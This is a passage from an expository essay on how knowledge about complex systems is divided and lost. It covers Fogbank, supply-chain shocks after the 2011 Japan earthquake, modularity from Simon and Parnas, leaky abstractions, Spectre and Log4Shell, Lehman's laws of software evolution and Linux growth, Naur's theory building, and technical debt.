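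MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies, yet still needed about four years after the war to build a copy. Several later nuclear programmes took longer than the original American one, although their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. This evidence is suggestive at best, because those countries also had fewer resources and trouble getting uranium or plutonium. The first designers had also begun without any of this skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people could invent the bomb again, but thought it would take real work.

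The United States soon had to relearn a smaller part of the craft, how to make a warhead material called Fogbank. When the National Nuclear Security Administration rebuilt its lost process, the results had problems its staff could not at first explain. In a 2009 article, Los Alamos National Laboratory traced the problems to a missing impurity. The old process had produced material containing this impurity, which Fogbank needed, but modern purification removed it.

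The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so their records did not list it as something to preserve. The navy had likewise not known which property of lemons prevented scurvy. Better records would have helped the agency with the rest of the process, but probably not with the impurity. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems.

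A community can therefore lack knowledge that its members appear to have collectively. Some knowledge survives only while people keep doing the work in the same way and with the same materials.

### Suppliers that buyers did not know they shared

Supply chains can also fail when everyone knows their own job well, because hardly anyone knows how all the companies connect. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami and a nuclear accident at Fukushima. Within weeks, American car dealers could no longer freely order cars in certain colours.

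The colours contained Xirallic, a glittering pigment that the German company Merck KGaA made at only one factory in the world, according to CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011). The factory was in Onahama, close to the damaged nuclear plant. Just Auto reported that Chrysler limited orders in ten colours and that Ford stopped taking orders for pick-up trucks in "tuxedo black". WardsAuto's *Ford Mitigates Paint Shortages* reported that Ford and others rushed to find alternative paints. CHEManager's *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan* reported that the factory restarted on 8 May and that Merck expected normal output in June.

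Merck sold the pigment to paint makers such as BASF, which sold paint to the car companies. A car company could therefore have bought paint from two firms and still have depended on Onahama for both. The company would have had little warning from the price of the paint, which reflected the cost of making the pigment. Making it all in one place may well have kept that cost down. In principle, someone who saw the danger could have stored pigment and sold it at a profit after the earthquake, but that person would first have had to know that there was only one factory. Once the factory closed, a higher price could encourage buyers to use less Xirallic but could not quickly produce a second supplier.

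After an earlier earthquake, in Niigata, several large Japanese companies had spread their orders among more suppliers to protect themselves from this kind of trouble. But many of those suppliers bought parts from the same few manufacturers. *Japan's Recovery from a Spatial Economics Perspective*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, calls this an "unintended concentration" and attributes it partly to economies of scale. Companies had pictured their supply chains as pyramids that grew wider at each level down, but some were closer to diamonds, with a single firm at the bottom.

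Suppose a company buys a part from two suppliers, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both will fail in about 1 year in 400. Now suppose both suppliers depend on the same factory, which has a 4% chance of failing, and each has a further 1% chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each supplier still fails about 5% of the time, so its record looks the same, but both now fail together in about 1 year in 25.

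Microcontrollers, the chips that control parts of a car, caused more serious trouble than paint. The Japanese company Renesas had about 40% of the world market for the advanced types used in cars, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies. When it cut production, carmakers around the world had to reduce or halt theirs. Toyota received these chips through direct suppliers such as Denso, according to Matsuo's *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*.

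Many manufacturers also kept only small stocks of parts, following the "just in time" methods that Japanese companies had made popular. This saved money but left them with few spare parts if deliveries stopped. McDonald (2011) reported in *Japan quake stirs unease about global supply chain* that factories as far away as Louisiana had to close.

### Measuring how far the damage spread

News reports mostly cover the most striking shortages, so they are a poor guide to how far the damage spread. Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei, Yukiko Saito and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi (2020) measured the spread using the records of a Japanese credit-reporting agency, in which companies name their suppliers and customers. They had sales figures for 750,237 firms and identified 20,861 firms with headquarters in the disaster area. The average firm had five or six suppliers and about as many customers, but the largest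 had thousands of each.

They then counted how many links separated every other firm from the disaster area. A direct customer of a firm there was one link away, that customer's customer was two links away, and so on, with suppliers counted the same way. To avoid counting direct damage, they left out every firm with headquarters in the four worst-hit prefectures. They compared the sales growth of firms up to four links away with that of firms in the same prefecture and industry that were at least five links away.

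In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among direct customers of disaster-area firms than in the comparison group, and 3.1 points lower among direct suppliers. The effect was weaker further along the supply chain, at 2.8 points for customers of customers and 2.1 points for suppliers of suppliers. Four links away, it was still 2.1 points for customers and 1.0 for suppliers. Firms in the disaster area grew 3.3 points more slowly than firms in the rest of Japan, but the rest of Japan included many customers and suppliers whose growth had also slowed.

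Carvalho and colleagues tested several other explanations. The groups had grown at similar rates before the earthquake. Power cuts could not account for the result, because the pattern was similar in western Japan, where the largely separate electricity grid kept running. When they replaced the real links between firms with random ones, the effect almost vanished. But the agency recorded only where each firm had its headquarters, so some customers may have had damaged factories of their own. Among firms with a single plant, where this could not happen, the effect on direct customers and suppliers was smaller, at 2.3 points.

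The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their slowdown alone would have cut national growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Using an economic model, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the whole disaster cut growth by 0.47 points. When they removed the trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country from the model, the loss was 0.21 points, so those links more than doubled the damage. Unlike the sales figures, both model estimates depend on assumptions about how easily firms can replace one input with another.

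### What buyers can see now

After the earthquake, companies began trying to find out who supplied their suppliers. According to DigiKey's *Japan Earthquake, One Year Later*, the network equipment maker Cisco had known about its direct suppliers but much less about the firms that provided their materials, and had started to map those firms.

Fourteen years later, a dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker few drivers had heard of, stopped car production again. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, and its simple chips often cost a few cents each. It makes many of them in Europe but sends most of those to China for packaging, the step that turns a slice of silicon into a usable component. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions, citing concerns about its management and the security of supply. A few days later China blocked exports of Nexperia's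 products from its Chinese plants.

By the end of October, Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America. Volkswagen explained that Nexperia was not one of its direct suppliers, but that some of the components it bought contained Nexperia chips. Other companies made similar chips, but manufacturers could not switch to them at once, because a new car part usually needs testing and approval first. China began to allow some exports in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

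Surveys suggest that most companies still know little about their supply chains beyond their direct suppliers. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2021 that just under half of the companies it surveyed knew where their direct suppliers were and what main risks those suppliers faced. Only 2% knew as much about suppliers at the third level or beyond. In its 2024 survey, about 30% reported good visibility beyond their direct suppliers. McKinsey asked different questions in the two surveys, so the figures do not measure progress. Managers may also overestimate what they know.

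Mapping a supply chain is difficult partly because suppliers have reasons to keep their own sources secret. A customer or competitor who learned where a part came from could buy it there directly. The map also goes out of date whenever a supplier several levels down switches to a cheaper source. Even very powerful buyers struggle to trace their supplies. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that the US Department of Defense relied on more than 200,000 suppliers, and that the main federal database of purchases contained little information about where those suppliers made their goods.

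## Modules and layers as a way to manage complexity (1961–2021)

A carmaker can build cars without knowing where its suppliers get their materials. It needs to know what each part does, what it costs and how it fits, and can usually leave the rest to the supplier. Engineers often design technology to work this way. They divide it into modules, which are parts that people can build and change separately because everything else uses them only through a fixed interface. A wall socket is one such interface. A kettle maker needs to know the voltage and the arrangement of the holes, but nothing about the power station. According to the economist Langlois (1999), the connections would be an "unmanageable spaghetti tangle" without standard interfaces.

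### Two watchmakers

The best-known argument for building things from smaller assemblies is a parable in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, made watches with about 1,000 parts each, and customers kept telephoning them. Hora prospered, but Tempus lost his shop because his unfinished watch fell to pieces whenever he put it down to answer, and he had to start again. Hora first built assemblies of ten parts that held together on their own, then joined ten of these into a larger assembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answered the telephone, he lost only his work on the current assembly.

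Suppose that the telephone rings with probability *p* each time a watchmaker adds a piece, and that an assembly has *n* pieces. Let *E*ₙ be the average number of placements it takes to finish the assembly, including the wasted ones. The watchmaker needs *E*ₙ₋₁ placements to get all but one of the pieces in place, and then tries to add the last. With probability *p* the telephone rings and the whole job starts again, so *E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₙ. Working up from *E*₀ = 0 gives

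*E*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*.

If *p* is 1 in 100, Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements to finish a watch of 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.6 for an assembly of ten. Each of his watches takes 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,170 placements. Tempus needs roughly 1,970 times as many.

Simon's own answer was "about four thousand", twice as much. He counted five placements for each of Hora's attempts, roughly the number an interruption wastes. But about nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten placements. The slip hardly matters to the argument, and Simon did not treat the figure as a serious estimate of anything in nature.

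The size of Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. With 1 call per 1,000 placements, Tempus needs about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,120. If nobody ever called, Tempus would be faster, with 1,000 placements against Hora's 1,110, because Hora also has to join his assemblies together.

Simon used the parable to explain why so much in nature consists of parts within parts, such as cells within tissues within organs. Complicated things can arise much faster if the intermediate stages are stable. He thought solving problems worked similarly, and gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs, on average, about 50 billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs about 500.

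### Rooms and cubicles

Hora's method would let someone build a watch without understanding it. Simon had a separate argument about understanding, which he had worked out with the economist Albert Ando. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), they studied what they called nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact much more strongly within groups than between them.

Their example was a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The table below covers four of the eight cubicles in *The Architecture of Complexity*, two in room A and two in room B. Each number is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference.

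| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| A2 | 100 | – | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | – |

Suppose A1 starts at 30°C, A2 at 10°C, B1 at 12°C and B2 at 8°C. Heat flows from A1 to A2 at a rate of 100 × 20 = 2,000, but from A1 to B1 at only 2 × 18 = 36. Anyone predicting temperatures in room A over the next few hours can treat room B as constant and be nearly right. After that, room A will have settled at about 20°C and room B at about 10°C. Heat then flows between the rooms at (2 + 0 + 1 + 1) × 10 = 40. The earlier differences between cubicles no longer matter, so one thermometer in each room is enough to follow the whole building.

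Ando and Simon proved that this holds for nearly decomposable systems in general. Each group behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through totals or averages. A specialist can therefore study one part and treat the rest as constant, while someone who studies the whole can replace each part with a few summary figures. This gave scientists a way to study some of Weaver's "organized complexity", where effects do not average out across the whole system. Weak links can still do harm if there are enough of them, as they would to the insurance company in an epidemic.

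Very few conceivable systems have this property, but Simon thought it was common in nature. He also considered that it might only seem common because people mostly notice the systems they can understand. A system whose parts all affected one another about equally might be beyond human memory and calculation, so people could easily fail to notice or understand it. Simon left the matter open, though he thought his parable of the watchmakers gave one reason to expect nature to be built in parts. Researchers now ask whether the neural networks behind modern AI divide into parts in this way.

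### Deciding what to hide

People who write a program have to decide how to divide it into modules. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, noted that advocates of modules usually gave no advice about this. His example was a program that indexes lines of text, such as book titles, by every word in them. It takes "The Wealth of Nations" and repeatedly moves the first word to the end, which gives "Wealth of Nations The", "of Nations The Wealth" and "Nations The Wealth of". It does the same with every other title and then sorts all the lines alphabetically, so that a reader can look up a book under any word in its title. A good programmer could write this in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as if it were a large project.

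He expected most programmers to turn each step into a module. One module would read the titles, another would make the rearranged lines, a third would sort them, a fourth would print them, and a fifth would run the others in order. These modules would share tables in the computer's memory, so each programmer writing one would have to know how the tables were laid out.

In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the titles and no other module accesses the stored text directly. If the printing module needs the third letter of the second word of a line, it requests that letter through the storage module's interface. The printing module's author does not have to know where the letter is in memory.

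Parnas listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision to change | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected in Parnas's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the titles in memory at once | All | One |
| How to pack letters into memory | All | One |
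| Making an index of the rearranged lines instead of storing them in full | Three | One |
| Sorting everything at the start instead of when needed | At least two | One |

He called his principle information hiding. Each module should hide one design decision from all the other modules, and the decisions most worth hiding are those likely to change.

The two versions could even be identical once assembled into a running program. The division matters to the people who write, read and change the code. In the conventional version, a programmer can't understand the printing module without knowing something about how the program reads, rearranges and sorts the titles. Parnas believed that people could understand his version one module at a time, but he acknowledged that this was subjective. His evidence was a small program that students had built successfully, and he did not measure how long either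 version took to understand or change.

Hiding decisions also has drawbacks. Modules that constantly call one another for single letters run slowly unless the programmer has tools that remove the extra steps. The designer must also guess which decisions will change, and Parnas found that he had guessed wrong himself. His interface specified the order in which the rearranged lines would appear, although no other module depended on that order. This ruled out a version that produced the lines already in alphabetical order.

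### What modules are worth

Computer manufacturers had faced a similar problem with whole machines. *Design Rules*, a book by the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, describes how manufacturers had to design each new computer from scratch, while supporting older programs and machines became extremely difficult. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) summarises the book's account of how IBM solved the problem with the System/360, the first modular family of computers. The models, which IBM announced in 1964, shared fixed interfaces, so a customer could move to a larger one and keep using the same programs.

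Baldwin and Clark call such fixed interfaces design rules. According to notes on their work from the podcast The Innovation Show, design rules let people who had no part in the original design make things that work with it. An outside company that knew the rules could make a better disk drive for an IBM computer without IBM's help.

Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give three purposes for modules: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to allow for an uncertain future. They attribute the economic value of modules largely to the options they give designers. A designer can try a new version of one module and keep it only if it is better, without changing the rest of the system.

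A made-up example shows how much modularity can be worth. A company redesigns a computer's processor and its disk drive, and each redesign is equally likely to raise or lower the computer's value by £10. If the new parts only work together, the company has to accept both or neither. It gains £20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which is £5 on average. If the parts are separate modules, it can keep only the redesigns that turn out well, and its average gain is £10. With 100 parts instead of two, the average gain is about £40 for the all-or-nothing design and £500 for the modular one. These figures leave out the cost of designing the interfaces, which can be high.

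Modules also changed who made computers. In 1995 Andy Grove, the head of the chipmaker Intel, described how the computer industry had split into layers. Companies had once made nearly everything themselves, but by then some made chips, while others made computers, operating systems or applications.

### Layers that leak

A computer also consists of layers. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, describe it as a "tower of abstractions" that rests on physics and rises through circuits and processors to programming languages, applications and the web. Each layer is an interface that lets its users ignore how the layer beneath it works, so someone can write a web page without knowing anything about circuits.

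The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software, that nobody can ignore the lower levels completely. His example was how the internet delivers data. The basic method, IP, can lose packets of data or deliver them in the wrong order. A second method, TCP, runs on top of IP, requests any missing packets and puts them all in order. An email program can therefore treat the connection as reliable. But if the cable is cut, the message does not arrive, and if the network is overloaded, delivery slows down.

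Spolsky drew a law from cases like this: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." Database languages, for example, let a programmer request information without specifying how to find it. Yet some databases ran much faster if the programmer specified that *a* = *b*, *b* = *c* and *a* = *c*, even though the third condition follows from the first two. A programmer who knew only the language would not know why.

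Spolsky thought that abstractions save people time working but not time learning. Beginners can do a lot with a high-level tool until something goes wrong, and then they need to know what the tool was hiding. He concluded that becoming a good programmer was getting harder even as the tools got better.

Others thought he had overstated his case. *Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a reply published four days later, argued that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so cannot fail. It attributed apparent failures to faulty implementation or to choosing the wrong abstraction. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* quotes a critic who called the law "overly dogmatic", since software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers gives the same answers whatever the processor does underneath. The critic added that without abstractions, all code would be interdependent and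 impossible to maintain.

These objections are fair, but they do not remove the practical problem. TCP's specification does not guarantee speed, so a slow connection does not violate it, yet the person waiting for the email still has to deal with the delay.

In January 2018 researchers announced a far more serious case. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result and the program continues normally. Nearly all the layers above the processor relied on it to keep private data private, but *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that the discarded work could reveal such data to an attacker. A related flaw called Meltdown broke the same guarantee.

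McIlroy and colleagues, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, did not consider this an ordinary bug. The processors gave the right answers, as their specifications required, but the specifications did not cover how long the work took, and an attacker could learn secrets from the timing. Researchers had used timing to attack encryption since 1996, and chip designers knew that their processors guessed ahead, yet for decades experts overlooked what the two made possible together. The problem affected essentially every high-performance processor, billions in all. The engineers knew of no complete software fix, so they changed how Chrome kept web pages apart.

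### A part that nobody knew they had

Log4j is free software that keeps a log of what a program does. It is useful and easy to add, so programmers have built it into thousands of other software packages. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they accepted a feature, contributed by a member of the public, that was meant to make it easier to store and retrieve data. The feature also let attackers run programs on a computer if they could get the right text into its logs.

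An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, later nicknamed Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes what followed. The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache released a corrected version the next day. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Within five days, one internet company was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

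In one respect, the repair went as Parnas would have hoped, because the people who knew the flawed module corrected it in 16 days without having to understand any of the programs that used it. But each organisation then had to find and replace its own copies, and many did not know where they were. Apache had no list of users. Log4j was often inside a component of another product, so a company could be running it without having chosen it or heard of it. Carmakers had been in much the same position with the pigment in their paint, although they could see its glitter on the finished car.

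One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, about 18 years of full-time work for one person. Organisations that updated quickly soon had to update again, because researchers found more flaws and Apache released three more corrected versions before the end of December. In theory, a list of the components in each product, known as a software bill of materials, would have shown where Log4j was. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used such lists, and none reported finding a vulnerable copy with one. The lists had no consistent format and often lacked version numbers.

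The damage seems to have been smaller than many experts feared. By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it cautioned that many organisations did not record or report such attacks. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It concluded that a reviewer with the right experience could have spotted the danger in 2013, but the volunteers did not have the resources for such a review.

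Modules let people build, change and repair a system that none of them understands as a whole, provided that the interfaces cover everything that matters. What matters depends on who is asking. A programmer who added Log4j to a product needed to know how to record a message, which the interface covered. But a government department that bought the product needed to know whether it contained Log4j, and usually had nowhere to look that up.

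## The growth of software and the loss of its makers' understanding (1968–2026)

Modules limit how much each programmer needs to know, but only while the divisions between them last. A program in use keeps changing, often for decades, and many of the people who change it had no part in its design. In October 1968 about 50 specialists met at a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany, to discuss why large software projects so often ran late and contained so many errors. One well-known example was OS/360, IBM's operating system for its System/360 computers.

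### Twenty-one releases of OS/360

Meir Lehman studied programming at IBM in 1969 and wrote a confidential report that the company largely ignored. He and his colleague Laszlo Belady later studied OS/360, and in *A model of large program development* (1976) they used data from 21 of its releases. For each release, they recorded the number of modules in the system, the number that programmers had worked on, and the time since the previous release.

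OS/360 grew by about 200 modules per release. Its programmers worked on about 11 modules a day throughout, even though IBM changed their tools, methods and staffing. But the share of modules they had to work on for each release rose from about 14% at the start to about 62% by the twentieth release, roughly following the curve 0.14 + 0.0012*R*², where *R* is the release number.

Belady and Lehman used this share as a measure of complexity, though they admitted it was inadequate. The share depends on how much work a release contains as well as how tangled the system is. They also noticed that it was higher when the work went faster. They suspected that hurried programmers were fixing the symptoms of faults rather than the causes, and people on the project told them the same.

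Growth also seemed to have a safe limit of about 400 modules per release, which IBM exceeded three times. The first time, it had to issue an unplanned release to fix the problems. The other two releases brought delays and disappointing performance, and after the second of these, OS/360 split into at least two separate systems.

Belady and Lehman theorized about why an old program becomes hard to understand even if it has no more faults than before. Every round of repairs leaves some faults in place and introduces new ones, and some faults stay hidden until someone fixes another. In their model, the number of possible histories behind a fault doubles with each round, so by the tenth round there are 512. A programmer may then need to know the code's history as well as what it does now.

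### Eight laws

Lehman turned these observations into three laws in 1974, and by 1996 he had eight.

| Law | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Continuing change | People must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less satisfactory to use |
| Increasing complexity | Changes make a program more complex and harder to change, unless people work to prevent this |
| Self-regulation | Feedback regulates how a program evolves |
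| Conservation of organisational stability | The rate of work on a program tends to stay constant |
| Conservation of familiarity | The need to stay familiar with a program limits how fast it can grow |
| Continuing growth | People must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied |
| Declining quality | A program's quality seems to decline unless people adapt it to changes around it |
| Feedback system | Development involves feedback among many people at many levels |

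Lehman's law of continuing change applies to programs that are part of some activity in the world, which he called E-type programs. A payroll program is never finished, because governments change taxes and employers change how they pay people, whereas a program that finds square roots can be finished because the problem never changes. Using a program also leads people to think of new things they want from it.

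Complexity increases because of how people usually make these changes. Someone who needs a new tax rule working by Friday will probably add it wherever it fits, without redesigning anything. The addition may rely on a detail that Parnas would have hidden inside another module. The next programmer then has to know the original design and the exception to it. Programmers can reverse the damage by restructuring the code, but that takes time they could spend on new features.

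Conservation of familiarity is the law most directly about understanding. After each release, developers and users have to learn what changed. If too much changed at once, they make mistakes, and the next release has to be smaller while they catch up. Lehman reworded this law several times. In 1978 it described a safe amount of growth per release, such as 400 modules for OS/360. In 1980 it stated that the amount of change per release stays constant on average. The 1996 version states only that familiarity limits growth, which is much harder to test.

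### An equation for slowing down

The computer scientist Władysław Turski proposed an equation for how complexity slows growth. If *S*ᵢ is the number of modules in release *i* and *E* is a constant that represents effort, then

*S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *E*/*S*ᵢ₋₁².

Robles, Amor and colleagues, in *Evolution and Growth in Large Libre Software Projects*, explain why a program's growth might slow as it gets larger. A program with *n* modules has up to *n*(*n* − 1) connections between them, which is close to *n*² when *n* is large. If programmers have to consider all of these connections whenever they add something, the same effort adds fewer and fewer modules.

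Cubing both sides of the equation gives *S*ᵢ³ = *S*ᵢ₋₁³ + 3*E*, plus two terms that soon become too small to matter. The cube of the size therefore rises by about 3*E* with each release. Once the program is much larger than it was at the start, its size is roughly (3*Ei*)^(1/3), which is proportional to the cube root of the number of releases.

Suppose a program starts with 100 modules and its next release adds ten, so *E* is 100,000. The program reaches 200 modules after about 23 releases, but needs about 186 more to reach 400. At that size, the same effort adds fewer than one module per release.

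### Linux did not slow down

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, let researchers test the equation on programs Lehman had not studied. Linux was the obvious choice. Linus Torvalds began the operating system in 1991, and volunteers and companies have extended it ever since. Its core, the kernel, manages the computer's memory, processors and devices.

Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, examined 96 versions of the kernel in 2000. They had expected its growth to slow, especially as its many contributors worked with little central planning. Instead it sped up. Version 1.0 had about 165,000 lines in March 1994, and by January 2000 the kernel had more than two million. Leaving out comments and blank lines, its size closely followed

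*Y* = 0.21*X*² + 252*X* + 90,055,

where *X* is the number of days since version 1.0. On this curve, the kernel was growing by about 250 lines a day at the start and by almost 1,100 a day after 2,000 days.

Linux could grow this way largely because more than 60% of its code was drivers, which let the kernel operate particular devices such as network cards. Drivers are often long and complicated but relatively independent of one another. Turski's equation assumes that a new module might affect every existing one, whereas someone who writes a driver for a network card can usually ignore the driver for a sound card. In this respect Linux resembles Simon and Ando's building, whose rooms are well insulated from one another.

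Lehman called Linux an anomaly and objected to measuring it in lines of code when earlier researchers had counted modules. But *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) cites later work, some of it covering thousands of systems, in which the two measures gave comparable results.

Israeli and Feitelson's *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* covers 810 versions over 14 years, up to August 2008. The kernel's growth sped up until about 2003 and was then closer to linear. Torvalds had predicted in 1999 that growth would slow as the system matured, but by 2008 it had not.

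They also measured complexity directly, by counting the points in each function (a small named piece of code) where the program chooses between paths. By this measure, the whole kernel became more complex as it grew, but the typical function became simpler. The share of functions with a score above 10, a common warning level, fell from 15% to about 8%, mainly because programmers had added many small functions.

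That may not contradict the law of increasing complexity, which Israeli and Feitelson point out is very hard to refute. The law says that complexity rises unless someone works to reduce it, so a fall may only mean that someone did that work. Their measure also covers only the complexity inside each function. Lehman was more concerned with how the parts of a program depend on one another, and a program made of many simple functions can still be hard to follow as a whole.

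### Which laws survive

Herraiz and colleagues listed nine sets of results on open-source software, all of which supported the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. Eight conflicted at least partly with the law of increasing complexity. Most also conflicted with the laws of conservation of familiarity and a constant rate of work, although Israeli and Feitelson found some support for both in Linux. Researchers had hardly tested the law about feedback systems.

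In *Studying the evolution of PHP web applications* (2016), Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou reached similar conclusions from 30 projects written in PHP, a language for building websites. They confirmed that the projects kept changing and growing, but not that they became more complex. The number of decision points per line of code fell in 12 projects, rose in six and showed no clear trend in the other 12.

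The two surviving laws, that people keep changing the software they use and keep enlarging it, are also the least surprising. The evidence against increasing complexity is weaker than the count makes it appear, because many of these researchers inferred complexity from how fast a program grew. They also tended to choose still-active projects, which made them less likely to include any program so tangled that its developers had given up.

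How people organise their work also seems to matter. Herraiz and colleagues describe a 1988 thesis on the operating system Unix, in which Pirzada found that growth slowed in the commercial versions, as Lehman expected, while the academic and research versions grew rapidly. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the difference.

### What 43 million lines contain

Linux has kept growing. Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* reported that the kernel had doubled in size in just under ten years and was gaining about 400,000 lines with each version. In 2026, Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* put the kernel's size at over 43 million lines. OSTechNix counted about 32.4 million lines of code in an early release of that version, and the rest were comments and blank lines.

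Other counts are lower, because the total depends on the tool and what it includes. Techzine cites 40.4 million for the same version. According to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026), version 7.4 had 41.6 million lines by 1 November, of which 31.4 million were code. The curve that Godfrey and Tu fitted to the first six years gives 32.9 million for that date. The close match must be partly luck, since growth did not follow the curve throughout, but Turski's equation would have been far off.

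Nobody has read all of this. At one line per second for eight hours a day, the code alone would take more than four working years, and by then the kernel would have about ten million more lines. But hardly anyone needs to read it all. Drivers make up more than half of it, and the largest component, a driver for AMD graphics chips, has nearly 6.4 million lines. Much of that driver consists of lists of hardware definitions, which people look up when they need them, and a computer without an AMD graphics chip doesn't use the driver at all. Godfrey and Tu found in 2000 that a working copy of the kernel typically included only 15–50% of the source files.

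Any one person therefore needs to understand far less than the number of lines suggests. Knowledge of Linux is mostly spread among its maintainers, who are responsible for different parts. Whether anyone still understands a part matters more than its length.

### Programs that outlive their theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers develop, with the code as a by-product. He called this understanding a theory. Someone who has it can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it and why the part is written as it is, and can see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought nobody could write all of this down, much as Polanyi had argued about other skills.

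One of Naur's examples was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different machine. The original group gave them the annotated code and extensive design notes, and advised them in person. Even so, several of the second group's main proposals ignored features the compiler already had for such purposes, and instead added patches that would have spoiled its simple design. The original programmers saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure.

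Other programmers later took over the compiler without this help. About ten years on, one of its first programmers looked at it again and could still see the original structure, but so many additions surrounded that structure that it was no longer useful.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, so its users may not notice the loss until they ask for a change that nobody knows how to make well. Such a loss of knowledge is unusual. When the United States forgot how to make Fogbank, it could not produce any. Many legacy systems, which are old systems that people still use but find hard to change or replace, are probably dead in this sense. They include some of the programs that banks and governments depend on, written in COBOL, a language from 1959.

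Naur claimed that documents alone cannot revive a program's theory, and he thought a new team would often do better to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. Two examples from his own experience are not enough to establish this, and a rewrite can lose rules that survive only in the old code. His advice for keeping a program alive is easier to accept. He wanted newcomers to work closely with people who already have the theory, which is also how the British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. Linux has outlasted many of its early contributors, so a theory can evidently pass to new people while enough of those who hold it remain.

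For *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems* (1988), Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large projects. They found that knowledge of the field the software was meant for was "thinly spread". A programmer on a telephone system, for example, might write excellent code but know little about how telephone companies work. Many people understood particular components, but few understood how everything fitted together.

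Projects often relied on one or two exceptional designers who understood the whole system. These designers had great influence over the design and spent much of their time explaining it to everyone else. Curtis and his colleagues interviewed people but did not test what anyone understood, so their findings cannot show exactly how rare such designers were. But if only one or two people understand a whole system, a project may lose that understanding when they resign.

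### Borrowing against the future

In 1992 the American programmer Ward Cunningham explained the problem in terms familiar to people in finance. His team was writing WyCash, a program for managing investments, and he compared releasing its first version to taking out a loan. A little debt speeds up development, provided the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until then, the interest is the extra work that the imperfect code causes. Programmers now use "technical debt" for the future work created by shortcuts in code.

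Suppose a team can add a feature properly in 15 days or with a shortcut in 10. The shortcut makes later changes slower, which adds one day of work a month. After five months the extra work has cancelled out the time saved, and after two years it totals 24 days. If each workaround also makes the code a little worse, so that the monthly extra work grows by 10% each month, the two-year total is about 88 days. But if the company retires the program after three months, the shortcut was a good decision because it saved time overall.

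Unlike a borrower, who usually knows the interest rate in advance, a programmer has to guess how much extra work badly written code will cause. The amount depends on how often people will need to change it, and code that nobody touches may cause no extra work for years.

Cunningham explained in 2009 that he had never meant his debt metaphor to excuse careless code. His team learned more about finance as it worked, and the debt was the growing gap between the team's current understanding and the older understanding reflected in the program. It could build up even if everyone had written the best code they could at the time. Programmers have since begun to use "cognitive debt" for the opposite problem, in which a team understands too little about its software to change it safely. This can happen when AI writes the code.

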